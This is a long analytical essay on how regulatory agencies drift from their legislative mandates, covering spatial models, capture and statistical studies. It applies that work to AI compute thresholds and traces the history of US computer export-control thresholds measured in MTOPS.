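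Now suppose the example also includes a group that prefers the law at 40 and has the right to challenge the agency. A challenge would return policy to 40, but it is worth the group's trouble only if policy has moved more than six points. The agency can therefore move policy to 46 without giving the group a reason to act. The threat of a challenge restrains the agency more than the Senate does, and if the agency has judged the group correctly, no challenge occurs. A lack of challenges is therefore consistent with both a loyal agency and one that has drifted as far as it can without provoking one.

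Alarms protect only the people who can use them. AI developers have lawyers and a direct stake in the rules, while the future victims of an engineered pandemic don't know they will be victims. If developers were the only ones who could complain, the alarm would stop drift towards strictness at 46 but allow drift down to 30. Secrecy weakens the alarm further, because most outsiders can't see the NSA's classified benchmark and so can't complain about it.

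The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American agencies to announce that they are considering a rule, invite comments, and connect their decision to the evidence. McNollgast treats these requirements as tools of political control as well as safeguards of fairness. An agency that has to give notice can't surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has supporters. Legislators learn from the comments who stands to lose, and the delay gives them time to intervene. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a related lesson for governments that might one day delegate such decisions to AI systems: a court that can't judge whether a technical decision is right can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record.

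The burden of proof may matter more than any of this. An American drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that a new chemical was hazardous before regulating it. By McNollgast's account, the EPA had not managed to regulate any of the 50,000 chemicals in commerce under these provisions. When the evidence is uncertain, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Tests of dangerous capabilities often give uncertain results, so the European Commission's decision to make developers prove that their models don't belong in the systemic-risk group could have more effect than a modest change in the compute threshold.

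A legislature can combine these tools to "stack the deck", giving the groups that won the fight over the law a strong position in the agency's procedures so that the agency keeps making decisions they like as circumstances change. McCubbins and colleagues called this running on "autopilot". Congress takes procedure seriously enough to change it. In 1970 it left the EPA's rulemaking under the Clean Air Act informal and flexible. In 1977, as McCubbins and colleagues recount, it required a fuller written record and a clearer statement of the agency's intentions and reasons.

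It is less clear that deck-stacking works. Glen Robinson, another commentator on the 1989 article, objected that the model was too general to show how procedures could serve a specific political aim. The statistical evidence is mixed. *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design* finds patterns consistent with coalitions designing agencies to hinder their successors, but *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* finds that Medicare officials responded more to doctors facing fee cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

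### Why legislators might accept some drift

Legislators may also knowingly accept an agency's drift. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, ask how a deadlocked legislature can cope with policy drift. If legislators can't agree on updates, they may prefer an agency that departs a little from their wishes to a fixed rule that departs a lot.

In the 2012 draft, Callander and Krehbiel model this over two periods. The legislature can act only with the consent of members on both flanks. At the start, it either fixes a rule or lets an agency choose one. Between the periods, an outside change makes every rule stricter or laxer in its effects. Everyone sees the change when it happens, but no one can predict its direction. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their own ideal, so one large miss is worse than two half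 its size.

The House at 30 and the Senate at 50 can stand in for the two flanks. Suppose that technology will make any rule either ten points stricter or ten points laxer, with equal probability. If Congress writes 40 into the statute, the outcome will be 40 now and either 30 or 50 later. Congress won't correct it, because whichever chamber gained from the change will block the correction. The House's expected loss over the two periods is

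(40 − 30)² + ½(50 − 30)² + ½(30 − 30)² = 100 + 200 + 0 = 300.

An agency with a free hand would adjust the rule and deliver its own preferred outcome, *a*, in both periods. The House would accept this if

2(a − 30)² ≤ 300, which means that a is at most about 42.2.

The same calculation for the Senate gives a minimum of about 37.8. Both chambers would therefore hand full control to an agency anywhere between 37.8 and 42.2, even though they can't agree on any change to the number in the statute. They accept up to about two points of bureaucratic drift to avoid ten points of policy drift. The deadlock that prevents Congress from updating the rule also prevents it from taking the power back, which makes the delegation reliable.

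Congress would give the agency at 70 a free hand only if it had misjudged the agency's views or had first appointed someone else.

Callander and Krehbiel also find that whoever writes the bill will usually restrict the agency, even if everyone would accept an unrestricted one. Suppose the House writes the bill and the agency wants an outcome of exactly 40, the level set in the law. Their formula implies that the House will cap the strictness of the agency's rule at about 42.7. If technology makes the effect of any rule 10 points stricter, the agency lowers its rule to 30 and the outcome stays at 40. If technology makes the effect 10 points laxer, the agency needs to raise its rule to 50 but can only reach 42.7, so the outcome falls to 32.7.

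The Senate's expected loss is then

(40 − 50)² + ½(40 − 50)² + ½(32.7 − 50)² ≈ 100 + 50 + 150 = 300.

The Senate accepts that because it is no worse than a fixed statute. The House's loss is about 154, compared with 200 if the agency had full discretion. The House gives up some of the benefit of a steady outcome for a chance of a laxer one.

The FRONTIER Act's power over thresholds is similar, with a cap on strictness but no limit on relaxation. Based on the model, one possible reason for including such a power in a compromise bill is that sponsors who wanted a lighter law insisted on a rule that weakens when technology erodes it, and the others accepted because they expected nothing better. Another possible reason is a wish to stop the agency from expanding its own reach. Because algorithmic progress pushes mostly one way, the cap is more likely to bind than in a model where technology is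 equally likely to move either way.

### Discretion as a reward for learning

Callander and Krehbiel assume that everyone can see how the world has changed, but in practice somebody has to run tests to find out. They cite Gailmard and Patty (2007) for another reason to tolerate an agency's departures: discretion gives officials a motive to acquire expertise. An official who cares about policy will put more work into a subject if she can act on what she learns.

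In a small extension of the example, an official prefers an outcome of 45 and can find out, with some effort, whether technology has made rules ten points stricter or laxer. If the statute fixes the rule, this knowledge is useless to her. If she can choose the rule but doesn't study the question, she sets it at 45 and misses by ten points either way, for a loss of 100. If she does study the question, she can adjust the rule and lose nothing, so studying is worth up to 100 to her.

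Letting her change the rule in only one direction would reduce that incentive. If she could relax the rule from 45 but not tighten it, she could correct only one of the two possible misses, and studying would be worth 50. A legislature that restricts an agency in this way reduces drift but may leave the agency's officials less informed.

The AI record fits this theory only partly. The British institute has built considerable expertise without any power over thresholds, perhaps because its researchers value publishing their findings and helping developers fix problems. Staff left CAISI after it had to stop publishing, as the theory would predict, but they may have had other reasons.

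### Capture, and how to prove it

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. On this view, an agency may be captured from the start, so it could follow its mandate perfectly and still serve the companies it regulates.

McNollgast gives the example of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress originally required the commission to have outside groups write its safety rules, but usually gave it less money than a rule cost to prepare. The only groups willing to pay the difference were testing organisations sponsored by manufacturers or consumer groups. In 1981 Congress went further and required the commission to let trade associations develop voluntary standards for every problem it identified. The industry's influence came from the law itself, so comparing the commission's conduct with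 its mandate would not have revealed it. The same could be true of the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations, since developers would choose and pay them.

According to McNollgast, Congress is most likely to create a captured agency when a policy matters a great deal to a small group and very little to anyone else. A rule on how to count the compute behind a distilled model probably fits that description, but a decision to withdraw a popular chatbot does not.

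Any rule that helps an industry can look like capture, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard of evidence in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in terms others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to bring it about.

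Few accusations against AI bodies would meet that standard yet. Cutting the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30 helped developers, but the published accounts don't show that developers caused the cut, or that another 60 days would have made the public safer. An official who sincerely thinks long reviews are wasteful could have made the same decision.

### Where the assumptions give way

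The agency in the first example could safely set 50 because it knew what the Senate wanted. Suppose instead that the Senate is equally likely to prefer 45 or 55, and that the House writes any new bill. If the agency sets 55 and the Senate prefers 55, the policy stands. If the Senate prefers 45, the House can bring policy down to 35, which the Senate finds no worse than 55. The average outcome is 45, which the agency could get without risk by setting 45. A cautious agency would therefore set 45, and uncertainty alone would halve the drift.

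Legislators can also be wrong about what the agency prefers. Evaluators of frontier models have no voting records, and an expert's views on biological weapons may reveal little about her views on loss of control. If Congress gave full discretion to an agency that it thought preferred 40 but that actually preferred 50, the Senate would block any attempt to overturn the agency's choice.

The single scale is a bigger simplification. American policy since 2023, for example, has gained a threshold for hacking and lost one for biology. With several dimensions, a legislature may not have a stable preference at all. Suppose three legislators rank a low compute threshold, a hard capability test and outside audits as follows:

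- threshold, test, audits
- test, audits, threshold
- audits, threshold, test.

Majorities of two to one prefer the threshold to the test, the test to audits, and audits to the threshold. Whatever the agency chose, a majority would prefer something else, so a critic could always accuse the agency of ignoring the majority.

The models also treat the original bargain as a single point. Jorgensen and Shepsle's doubts about legislative intent apply directly to the 40 in the example. If the coalition left its meaning open, and its members would have defended readings anywhere from 35 to 48, an agency at 50 has drifted by anywhere from two to fifteen points. The AI Act's instruction to keep its thresholds in line with the state of the art is at least as vague.

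These weaknesses affect the exact numbers more than the predictions about when policy will move and in whose favour. Some of the predictions overlap. For instance, a stricter rule after an election could come from new politicians or from an agency that already wanted the rule and now has enough support to adopt it. The table therefore includes evidence that would count against each theory.

| Theory | What one would observe | What would count against it |
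|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic drift | Policy moves towards the staff's known views without an election or new evidence, and stops where one chamber or the president will still protect it | The body often decides against its staff's views, although nobody could have reversed it |
| Coalitional drift | Policy moves after elections, new appointments or budget threats, while the statute stays the same | Policy stays put after a large change in who holds power |
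| Drift that legislators accept | A deadlocked legislature delegates to a body with moderate views; the body changes its rule often, and the rule's effects stay fairly steady | Legislators knowingly give a free hand to a body with extreme views, or easily take the power back |
| Discretion as a reward for expertise | Bodies with more discretion do more research and change their rules because of it; specialists leave when they lose influence | Bodies without discretion are just as expert |
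| Capture | Policy moves towards what the regulated companies asked for, without new evidence that would justify it | The body repeatedly makes costly decisions against the companies that dominate the industry |

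## Statistical studies: how far agencies follow those who created them

Political scientists have tested these theories on agencies that regulate medicines, mines, telephone companies and much else. AI bodies are still too few and too new for such studies. The older work helps us judge which kinds of drift are common, but very little of it measures drift directly. Most of it measures something related, such as how an agency's work changes after an election or how long a legislature's instructions are.

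### What changes after an election

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied seven US agencies from the late Carter administration to the early Reagan administration. Reagan took office in 1981 promising less regulation, so an agency that followed elections should have changed visibly. They tracked each agency's output over time and checked whether it shifted when politicians used a tool such as a new appointment, a budget cut, a new law or a reorganisation.

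In its simplest form, the method fits this equation:

output in month *t* = usual level + *b* × (0 before the event, 1 after it) + noise.

If an agency averaged 100 inspections a month before a new head arrived and 60 afterwards, *b* is −40. The researcher then has to rule out other causes, such as a recession that closed some of the factories the agency used to inspect.

All seven agencies responded, most strongly to appointments and less to budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. This ranking is more informative about drift than the fact that all seven responded. If new appointees change policy more than new laws do, much of the policy change happens while the statute stays the same, as the theory of coalitional drift predicts. The White House used the same tool in April 2026, when it removed CAISI's head after four days in the job.

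Seven out of seven is limited evidence about agencies in general. If only 65 percent of all agencies responded to politicians, a random sample of seven would still all respond about 5 percent of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). These seven also weren't a random sample, and few presidents have pushed as hard against regulation as Reagan did in his first years.

In 1988, Wood found a more complicated pattern in how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act. Enforcement fell for a while under Reagan, and then the agency raised it again against his wishes. Wood concluded that an agency with ample resources and enough zeal can move in the opposite direction from the one its superiors want. If the president is the principal, this is a clear case of bureaucratic drift. But Congress had passed the Clean Air Act to reduce pollution and hadn't repealed it, so the staff could say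 they were defending their mandate from a president who disliked it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, raises the same difficulty. In the late 1970s its critics called it a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, list the usual evidence for such claims: Congress held few oversight hearings, barely examined appointments and budgets, and often knew little about what agencies did. But the threat of punishment can make an agency comply without Congress having to act, so this evidence fits an obedient agency as well as a runaway one. Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC had been doing what its Senate oversight subcommittee wanted until the subcommittee's membership changed. The new members attacked the commission for policies their predecessors had encouraged.

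Making an agency independent seems to reduce this pressure less than one might expect. American independent commissions have several members with fixed terms, so a new president can't replace them all at once. *Not So Independent Agencies* found no support for its initial theory that presidents could quickly appoint a majority of commissioners who agreed with them, but its data did suggest that presidents had gained more control over these commissions. Because the parties have moved further apart, a president who eventually gets a majority can rely on it more.

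Congress may also weaken its own influence over agencies by dividing oversight among several committees. Clinton et al. (2014) used a survey of federal executives to compare the influence of the president and Congress over agency policy, and found that Congress had less influence relative to the president when more committees oversaw the agency. Each committee gives its members a chance to hold hearings and be seen to act, but it is harder for several committees to agree on a response. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. If both went on to oversee the new Under Secretary, this finding suggests that the president would gain influence relative to Congress. However, the survey measures executives' beliefs about influence, and they may notice a call from the White House more than the unspoken expectations of a committee they deal with every month.

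### How much room a law leaves

Other researchers have counted what legislatures put into the law in the first place. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They calculated the share of each law's major provisions that gave authority to the executive branch. They then reduced this share according to how many of 14 types of constraint the law contained, including deadlines, reporting requirements and rights of appeal:

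discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − share of constraint types used).

Suppose a law has 20 major provisions, 12 of which delegate authority, and uses 7 of the 14 types of constraint. Its discretion score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress granted less discretion when the other party held the presidency, which fits the theory that legislators restrict agencies they distrust. By the same logic, an AI law passed while one party holds Congress and the other the presidency should give the president's appointees less discretion than one passed while the same party holds both.

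John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They compared the length of laws on the same subject, assuming that longer laws usually give the bureaucracy more detailed instructions. Their samples included US state laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and labour laws in parliamentary democracies. Legislatures wrote longer laws when they had reason to distrust the executive and the capacity to write detailed laws, and shorter ones when they had other means of control, such as the power to veto an agency's rules afterwards.

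Neither book measures drift. A high discretion score means the agency has room to depart from legislators' wishes, but it may never do so. A low score could also be misleading, because both methods treat wording with very different effects as equivalent. Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would barely register in an index that counts provisions. Adding "or decrease" to it would lengthen the bill by only two words, but would let the Under Secretary bring smaller developers under the law. Both methods work better for comparing hundreds of laws than for judging one.

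### Independence on paper and in practice

European governments delegated a great deal to regulators in the 1980s and 1990s but kept formal ways of controlling them. Thatcher (2005), in *The third force?*, examined whether politicians in Britain, France, Germany and Italy used those controls between 1990 and 2001. He looked for appointments of party allies, early departures of agency members, reversals of agencies' decisions, and cuts to their budgets and powers. He found that politicians made little use of any of these controls.

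This seems to conflict with Wood and Waterman's finding that appointments were the strongest tool of political control in the United States, since European politicians apparently left that tool unused. Thatcher offers two explanations. Politicians may have controlled the agencies by other means, in which case the agencies had little real autonomy. Or they may have found independent agencies useful enough, and formal intervention to have enough drawbacks, that they put up with some decisions they disliked, in which case the agencies had a lot of autonomy. The second explanation fits the theory that legislators knowingly accept drift, but the records would look the same under either one.

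An earlier study, Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation*, also looked for signs of capture. Senior staff mostly came from outside the regulated industries and didn't move into them afterwards, and in some countries the companies fought their regulators in court. But the agencies had intervened much less in merger control, an important and visible part of their work. This would not have shown up in career histories alone. Regulators can be lenient without having worked for the companies or hoping to, perhaps because they share the companies' view of the market or fear losing in court.

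The insulation Thatcher found may not have lasted. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, report that national politicians have since politicised regulators as institutions. Thatcher's earlier study ended in 2001, too early to detect this. An AI body that ministers leave alone in its first five years could also be politicised later.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared the legal independence of a small set of western European regulators with their independence in practice. He judged the latter by evidence such as how often people moved between the agency and politics or industry, and how much outsiders influenced its budget and decisions. His method, fuzzy-set analysis, scores each agency from 0 to 1 on each measure. If legal independence were enough to produce independence in practice, every agency would score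 at least as high on practice as on law. If legal independence were required, no agency would score higher on practice than on law.

Maggetti found that independence in law is neither sufficient nor necessary for independence in practice. An agency that scores 0.9 for law and 0.4 for practice counts against sufficiency, and one that scores 0.3 for law and 0.8 for practice counts against necessity. The agency's age, the number of political actors who could block changes, and membership of European networks of regulators mattered more. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) repeat this conclusion in *The independence of regulatory authorities* for independence from both politicians and industry.

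This finding is a problem for the theory that legislators control agencies by designing their procedures, because it suggests that an agency's formal design predicts its behaviour poorly. It also gives some reason to expect AI bodies to have little independence at first, since all of them are young. But it may explain how the UK's AI Security Institute has kept a good deal of practical freedom without a statute to protect it.

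An independent regulator may ignore ministers but follow the law closely, or it may ignore both, so high independence wouldn't show that an agency had drifted from its mandate.

### When nobody is watching

Principal-agent theory assumes that agencies want to escape supervision and that their overseers want to supervise them. Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc argued in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability* (2015) that research on public agencies often finds the reverse. Overseers leave reports unread, ask few questions and impose few consequences, while agencies keep reporting and sometimes offer more than anyone requested. Schillemans and Busuioc call the overseers' neglect "forum drift", where the forum is whoever is entitled to an account from the agency.

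Their article makes a theoretical argument based on earlier studies, so it doesn't estimate how many overseers neglect their work. The agency behaviour it describes is well documented. *Why do public agencies seek accountability?* (2023) cites studies of agencies, local governments and social services that voluntarily adopted ways of being held to account. They may do this because they consider it part of the job, or because a good reputation protects them when something goes wrong.

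Voluntary reporting doesn't prove that an agency is loyal, because an agency that chooses what to report can highlight its successes and leave out decisions its overseers would dislike. But voluntary reporting is hard to explain if agencies are mainly trying to hide. It also leaves two possible explanations for an overseer's silence. Weingast and Moran's legislators are quiet because the agency already does what they want, whereas Schillemans and Busuioc's overseers have lost interest. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a case in which the agency did something the overseer clearly opposed. An attentive overseer would respond, while a neglectful one might not notice.

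Schillemans et al. later asked the heads of semi-autonomous agencies how accountable they felt. They received 498 replies, a response rate of 45 percent, from Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. The heads who replied may be the ones who take accountability most seriously. Even if every head had replied, the survey wouldn't have shown whether they followed their mandates, because a head who feels very accountable to a minister may be quick to neglect a law that the minister dislikes.

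If overseers tend to lose interest, policy drift becomes more likely even when the agency does its job well. California's Department of Technology could recommend a sensible new compute threshold for SB 53 every year, and the law would still go out of date if legislators ignored its reports.

### Advisers who change with the president

American agencies also get advice from more than 75,000 outside experts, who serve on over 1,000 federal advisory committees (Feinstein and Hemel 2020, *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*). The law requires each committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view.

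Feinstein and Hemel studied who sits on these committees and how agencies use them. They conclude that membership changes as political power shifts, unlike career civil servants, who stay from one president to the next. They call the committees a "shallow state", in contrast to the "deep state" of permanent officials. They see benefits in the committees because the advisers bring in outside information and make agencies more responsive to election results.

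Whether the turnover counts as drift depends on the committee's purpose. New members after an election are part of the design if the committee exists to help an elected government carry out its programme. But if its job is to report what the evidence shows about a health risk, its answer shouldn't depend on who won. The requirement of balance doesn't settle this. A panel of 20 experts might have 11 who favour a strict threshold for biological capabilities and 9 who favour a lenient one. If two lenient experts replace two strict ones, the split becomes 9 to 11. Both panels are about as balanced as a law could require, but the first would vote for the strict threshold and the second for the lenient one.

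The European Commission's scientific panel, and any panels the Under Secretary formed under the FRONTIER Act, would be exposed to the same effect. A researcher could look for changes in membership after each new Under Secretary or Commission takes office. To show drift, the researcher would also have to read the advice and show that it changed without new evidence.

More recent American data suggest that politicians are becoming more involved in scientific agencies. The Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced* counts political appointees who don't need Senate confirmation at environmental, health and science agencies. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most public medical research in the United States, had none for much of the period from 2009 to 2021 and now has seven. In many cases, the agencies that gained such appointees also lost the most career leaders. The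 Veterans Health Administration lost 24.7 percent of its senior career executives. Wood and Waterman's results suggest that more appointees would make agencies follow the president more closely. But the count doesn't show whether the appointees changed agency decisions, such as which research to fund.

### Does procedure slow agencies down?

Many legal scholars believe that notice-and-comment requirements, impact analysis and the threat of lawsuits have made rulemaking so slow that American agencies can hardly update their rules, a problem they call ossification. If they are right, procedures meant to prevent bureaucratic drift may be causing policy drift.

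Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the ossification thesis, which holds that procedural hurdles slow rule-writing and reduce the number of rules issued. They measured how many rules every active federal rule-writing agency issued from 1983 to 2006 and how long the rules took, and compared rules that faced more hurdles with rules that faced fewer. The results largely contradicted the thesis. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and procedural constraints were sometimes associated with faster completion, although this association weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. In a later article, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, they studied 1950 to 1990 and found only weak and mixed evidence that ossification was a serious problem.

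The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study by Anne Joseph O'Connell covering twenty years of federal rulemaking. Of the ten agencies she examined closely, nine took less than two years on average to complete a rule. Stuart Shapiro compared US states with different procedures and found that partisan politics, not procedures, affected the pace of rulemaking.

Averages are a weak guide to difficult rules, however. If 95 routine rules take one year each and five contested ones take five years each, the average is

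(95 × 1 + 5 × 5) ÷ 100 = 1.2 years.

A rule on which AI companies must pay for audits would probably be among the five. The data also can't show rules that an agency never proposed because it expected the process to be too much trouble, so an agency that had given up on its most difficult work might look very efficient.

If total AI compute grows roughly fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning forecast, it would grow about sixteenfold during even a two-year rulemaking. When technology changes that fast, policy drift can occur without a slow procedure. If the Yackees are right, removing hearings and comment periods wouldn't prevent much of that drift, and it would take away the record that outsiders need to check an agency's reasons.

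### Following politicians and following the law

The main weakness of this research is that most of it measures how agencies respond to politicians currently in office. An agency's mandate comes from the politicians who passed the law, and they may have left office decades ago.

To see how much this matters, suppose that Congress enacted a law at 40 on the previous section's scale of strictness and that a new president wants policy at 20. The table compares three agencies that start in different places or react differently.

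| Agency's policy before and after | Movement towards the president | Distance from the law before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 40, then 40 | 0 | 0, then 0 |
| 40, then 25 | 15 | 0, then 15 |
| 55, then 40 | 15 | 15, then 0 |

A study of responsiveness would give the agencies in the last two rows the same score, even though one has abandoned its mandate and the other has returned to it. The agency in the first row would look unresponsive, and a careless reader might call it a runaway bureaucracy, but it is doing exactly what the law requires.

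Researchers measure responsiveness partly because it is practical. They can use the voting records and public statements of presidents and legislators to place them on a scale, then see whether an agency moves towards them. This is harder to do with a statute, because researchers have only its text and some history, and its supporters may have disagreed about what it meant. The method also makes some theories easier to support than others. Elections and appointments have dates, so researchers know where to look for a sudden change, but there is no such break when an agency's staff slowly reinterpret a law over twenty years. It is therefore unsurprising that coalitional drift has the strongest statistical support, and bureaucratic drift may be more common than these studies suggest.

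CAISI and the UK institute have no statute, so researchers may be able to measure only their responsiveness. Researchers could compare each of the European Commission's later decisions on counting rules, designations and thresholds with the text of the AI Act.

Doing this for hundreds of agencies would probably require software that reads legal text. A language model could classify the purposes in each statute, match each rule to the purposes it serves, and track how the mix changes over the years. Few published studies have measured departure from statutory purpose this way across many agencies. Agencies know what wording their lawyers want, so an agency that had lost interest in preventing catastrophic risk could still open every document with a paragraph about it. The software would therefore have to compare what rules require rather than their stated purposes.

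The other difficulty is that serious drift may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rules depart from their statutes, and a program correctly classifies 90 percent of the rules that have drifted and 90 percent of those that haven't. It would flag 45 of the 50 drifted rules but also 95 of the 950 faithful ones, so only about a third of the 140 flagged rules would be real cases. Someone who knew the history of each rule would still have to read all 140 to find them.

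## Case histories of numerical thresholds: computers, banks and mergers

A single numerical threshold is easier to compare with the law behind it than the decisions of hundreds of agencies are, because every change to the number has a date and usually a published reason. The United States has used such thresholds to control computer exports, supervise large banks, track cash and review mergers, and the four numbers have moved in very different ways.

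### Computer exports: a thousandfold increase

The closest precedent for an AI compute threshold is the speed above which American companies needed a licence to export a computer. Fast computers are useful for forecasting the weather and for designing nuclear weapons. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), based on a computer's design. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes MTOPS as a guide to raw speed, not to how well a machine performs a particular task.

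From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, and exports to the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq, were essentially banned. The threshold mattered most for the third tier, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the threshold's successive values, most of which appear in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The first two rows predate the tiers.

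| Year of change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | the same |

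Between the 1994 change and the one in 2002, the threshold rose from 195 to 190,000, or about 970-fold, in eight years. If processor speeds double every 18 months, they increase by a factor of only

2^(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 40

over the same period. Part of the difference arose because 195 MTOPS was already out of date by 1994. Another part came from the machines that officials used for comparison. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the civilian threshold of 12,300 roughly matched a computer with eight Pentium processors that was due on the market in July 2000. The 2002 threshold matched one with 32 Itanium processors. The increase between the two splits into

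190,000 ÷ 12,300 ≈ 15.4 ≈ 4 (more processors) × 3.9 (faster processors).

Progress in processors therefore accounts for only a factor of about four, and the rest came from treating a much bigger machine as an ordinary product.

### The 1997 notification rule

The 1996 increase soon caused problems. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun Microsystems machine was found at a Chinese military research institute. In November 1997 Congress added new controls to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998.

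Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check afterwards that each computer was where it was supposed to be. In roughly the first 21 months, the government approved 4,092 computers for export to these countries, and 141 of those computers needed a licence.

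The president could change the 2,000 figure after sending Congress a report on the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US national security. The new level then took effect after 180 days, as the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) shows for one of the changes made in 2000. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56* refers to 2,000 MTOPS or "such other" level and doesn't limit changes to one direction, as the FRONTIER Act does, but every change was an increase.

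McCubbins and colleagues recommend this kind of procedure for preventing drift. It gave rival agencies a chance to object, made the executive explain itself, and gave Congress time to respond, but the executive could raise the threshold even if its explanation was inadequate.

### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed the reasons for each increase from 1996 onwards and found all of them wanting.

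The 1996 increase rested largely on a Stanford University study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that 7,000-MTOPS computers would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence behind this conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with such computers, but its principal author said the government lacked the data. The Defense Department didn't assess the threat either, because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how high-performance computers could help nuclear weapons programmes, but officials didn't use it. Export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

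The July 1999 increase was the first under the new law. The president's report covered foreign availability and military uses, but it discussed the computer industry's economic importance instead of the effect on national security. It concluded that computers of any speed could have significant military uses. The new thresholds therefore depended on which computers were "uncontrollable", a term that GAO couldn't evaluate because the report didn't define it. A study for Defense and Commerce had found that American companies and their partners dominated the world market for all but the less powerful machines, which suggests that the US still had some control.

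Two more increases followed in 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Commerce Department's rule for the second increase, attributed it to continuing technological advance in the computer industry. By then, people could link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) criticised the president's reports for ignoring clusters and for covering only selected military uses. It also reported that government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS had become an invalid measure.

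The January 2001 report acknowledged clusters, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that it omitted some military uses and the effect on national security. President Clinton said he would prefer to end these controls and recommended that his successor ask Congress to repeal the 1997 requirements. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

The evidence is most damaging for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. The review began after an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to request a change. Industry representatives told Defense officials that 32-processor Itanium machines would flood the market in early 2002, and the president's report named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. A market research firm's data showed no shipments in the first quarter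 of 2002. Commerce hadn't done a formal study of foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

Defense officials told the auditors that the new threshold was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control, not by military uses. A 2001 Energy Department study had found that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The new threshold was 19 times that level, too high to keep such machines from them.

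Commerce disputed these findings and said the administration's review had been thorough. The State Department conceded shortcomings but argued that clusters made the controls ineffective anyway. That argument is reasonable, though an October 2001 Defense analysis had concluded that a cluster couldn't match a single high-performance computer. Clusters are also harder to run, and under the higher threshold China no longer had to build one.

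### Changing the unit as well as the number

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old unit counted simple operations that mattered little for scientific work, so it could overstate some machines' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary computers from vector machines, specialised supercomputers that perform the same operation on many numbers at once.

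The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a vector machine's peak speed by 0.9 and other machines' by 0.3. A threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore translates into

0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine

0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion for any other machine.

Vector machines thus faced a limit three times as strict. Officials could have changed which computers needed a licence by changing the weights, without changing the 0.75 threshold.

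The new unit was an improvement, but the justification for the new threshold had some of the same gaps as before. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the agencies hadn't documented why they chose 0.75 over other levels. Of the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China without a licence. Commerce and Defense replied that a working group had compared data from many sources, and Defense added that many of the computers exported in that period were obsolete or becoming so. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer wants may still be useful to another country's military.

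Defense also said that listing every military use was impractical. It may well have been right, but the president's report didn't mention the problem, and the auditors saw no sign that the agencies had asked Congress to change the requirement.

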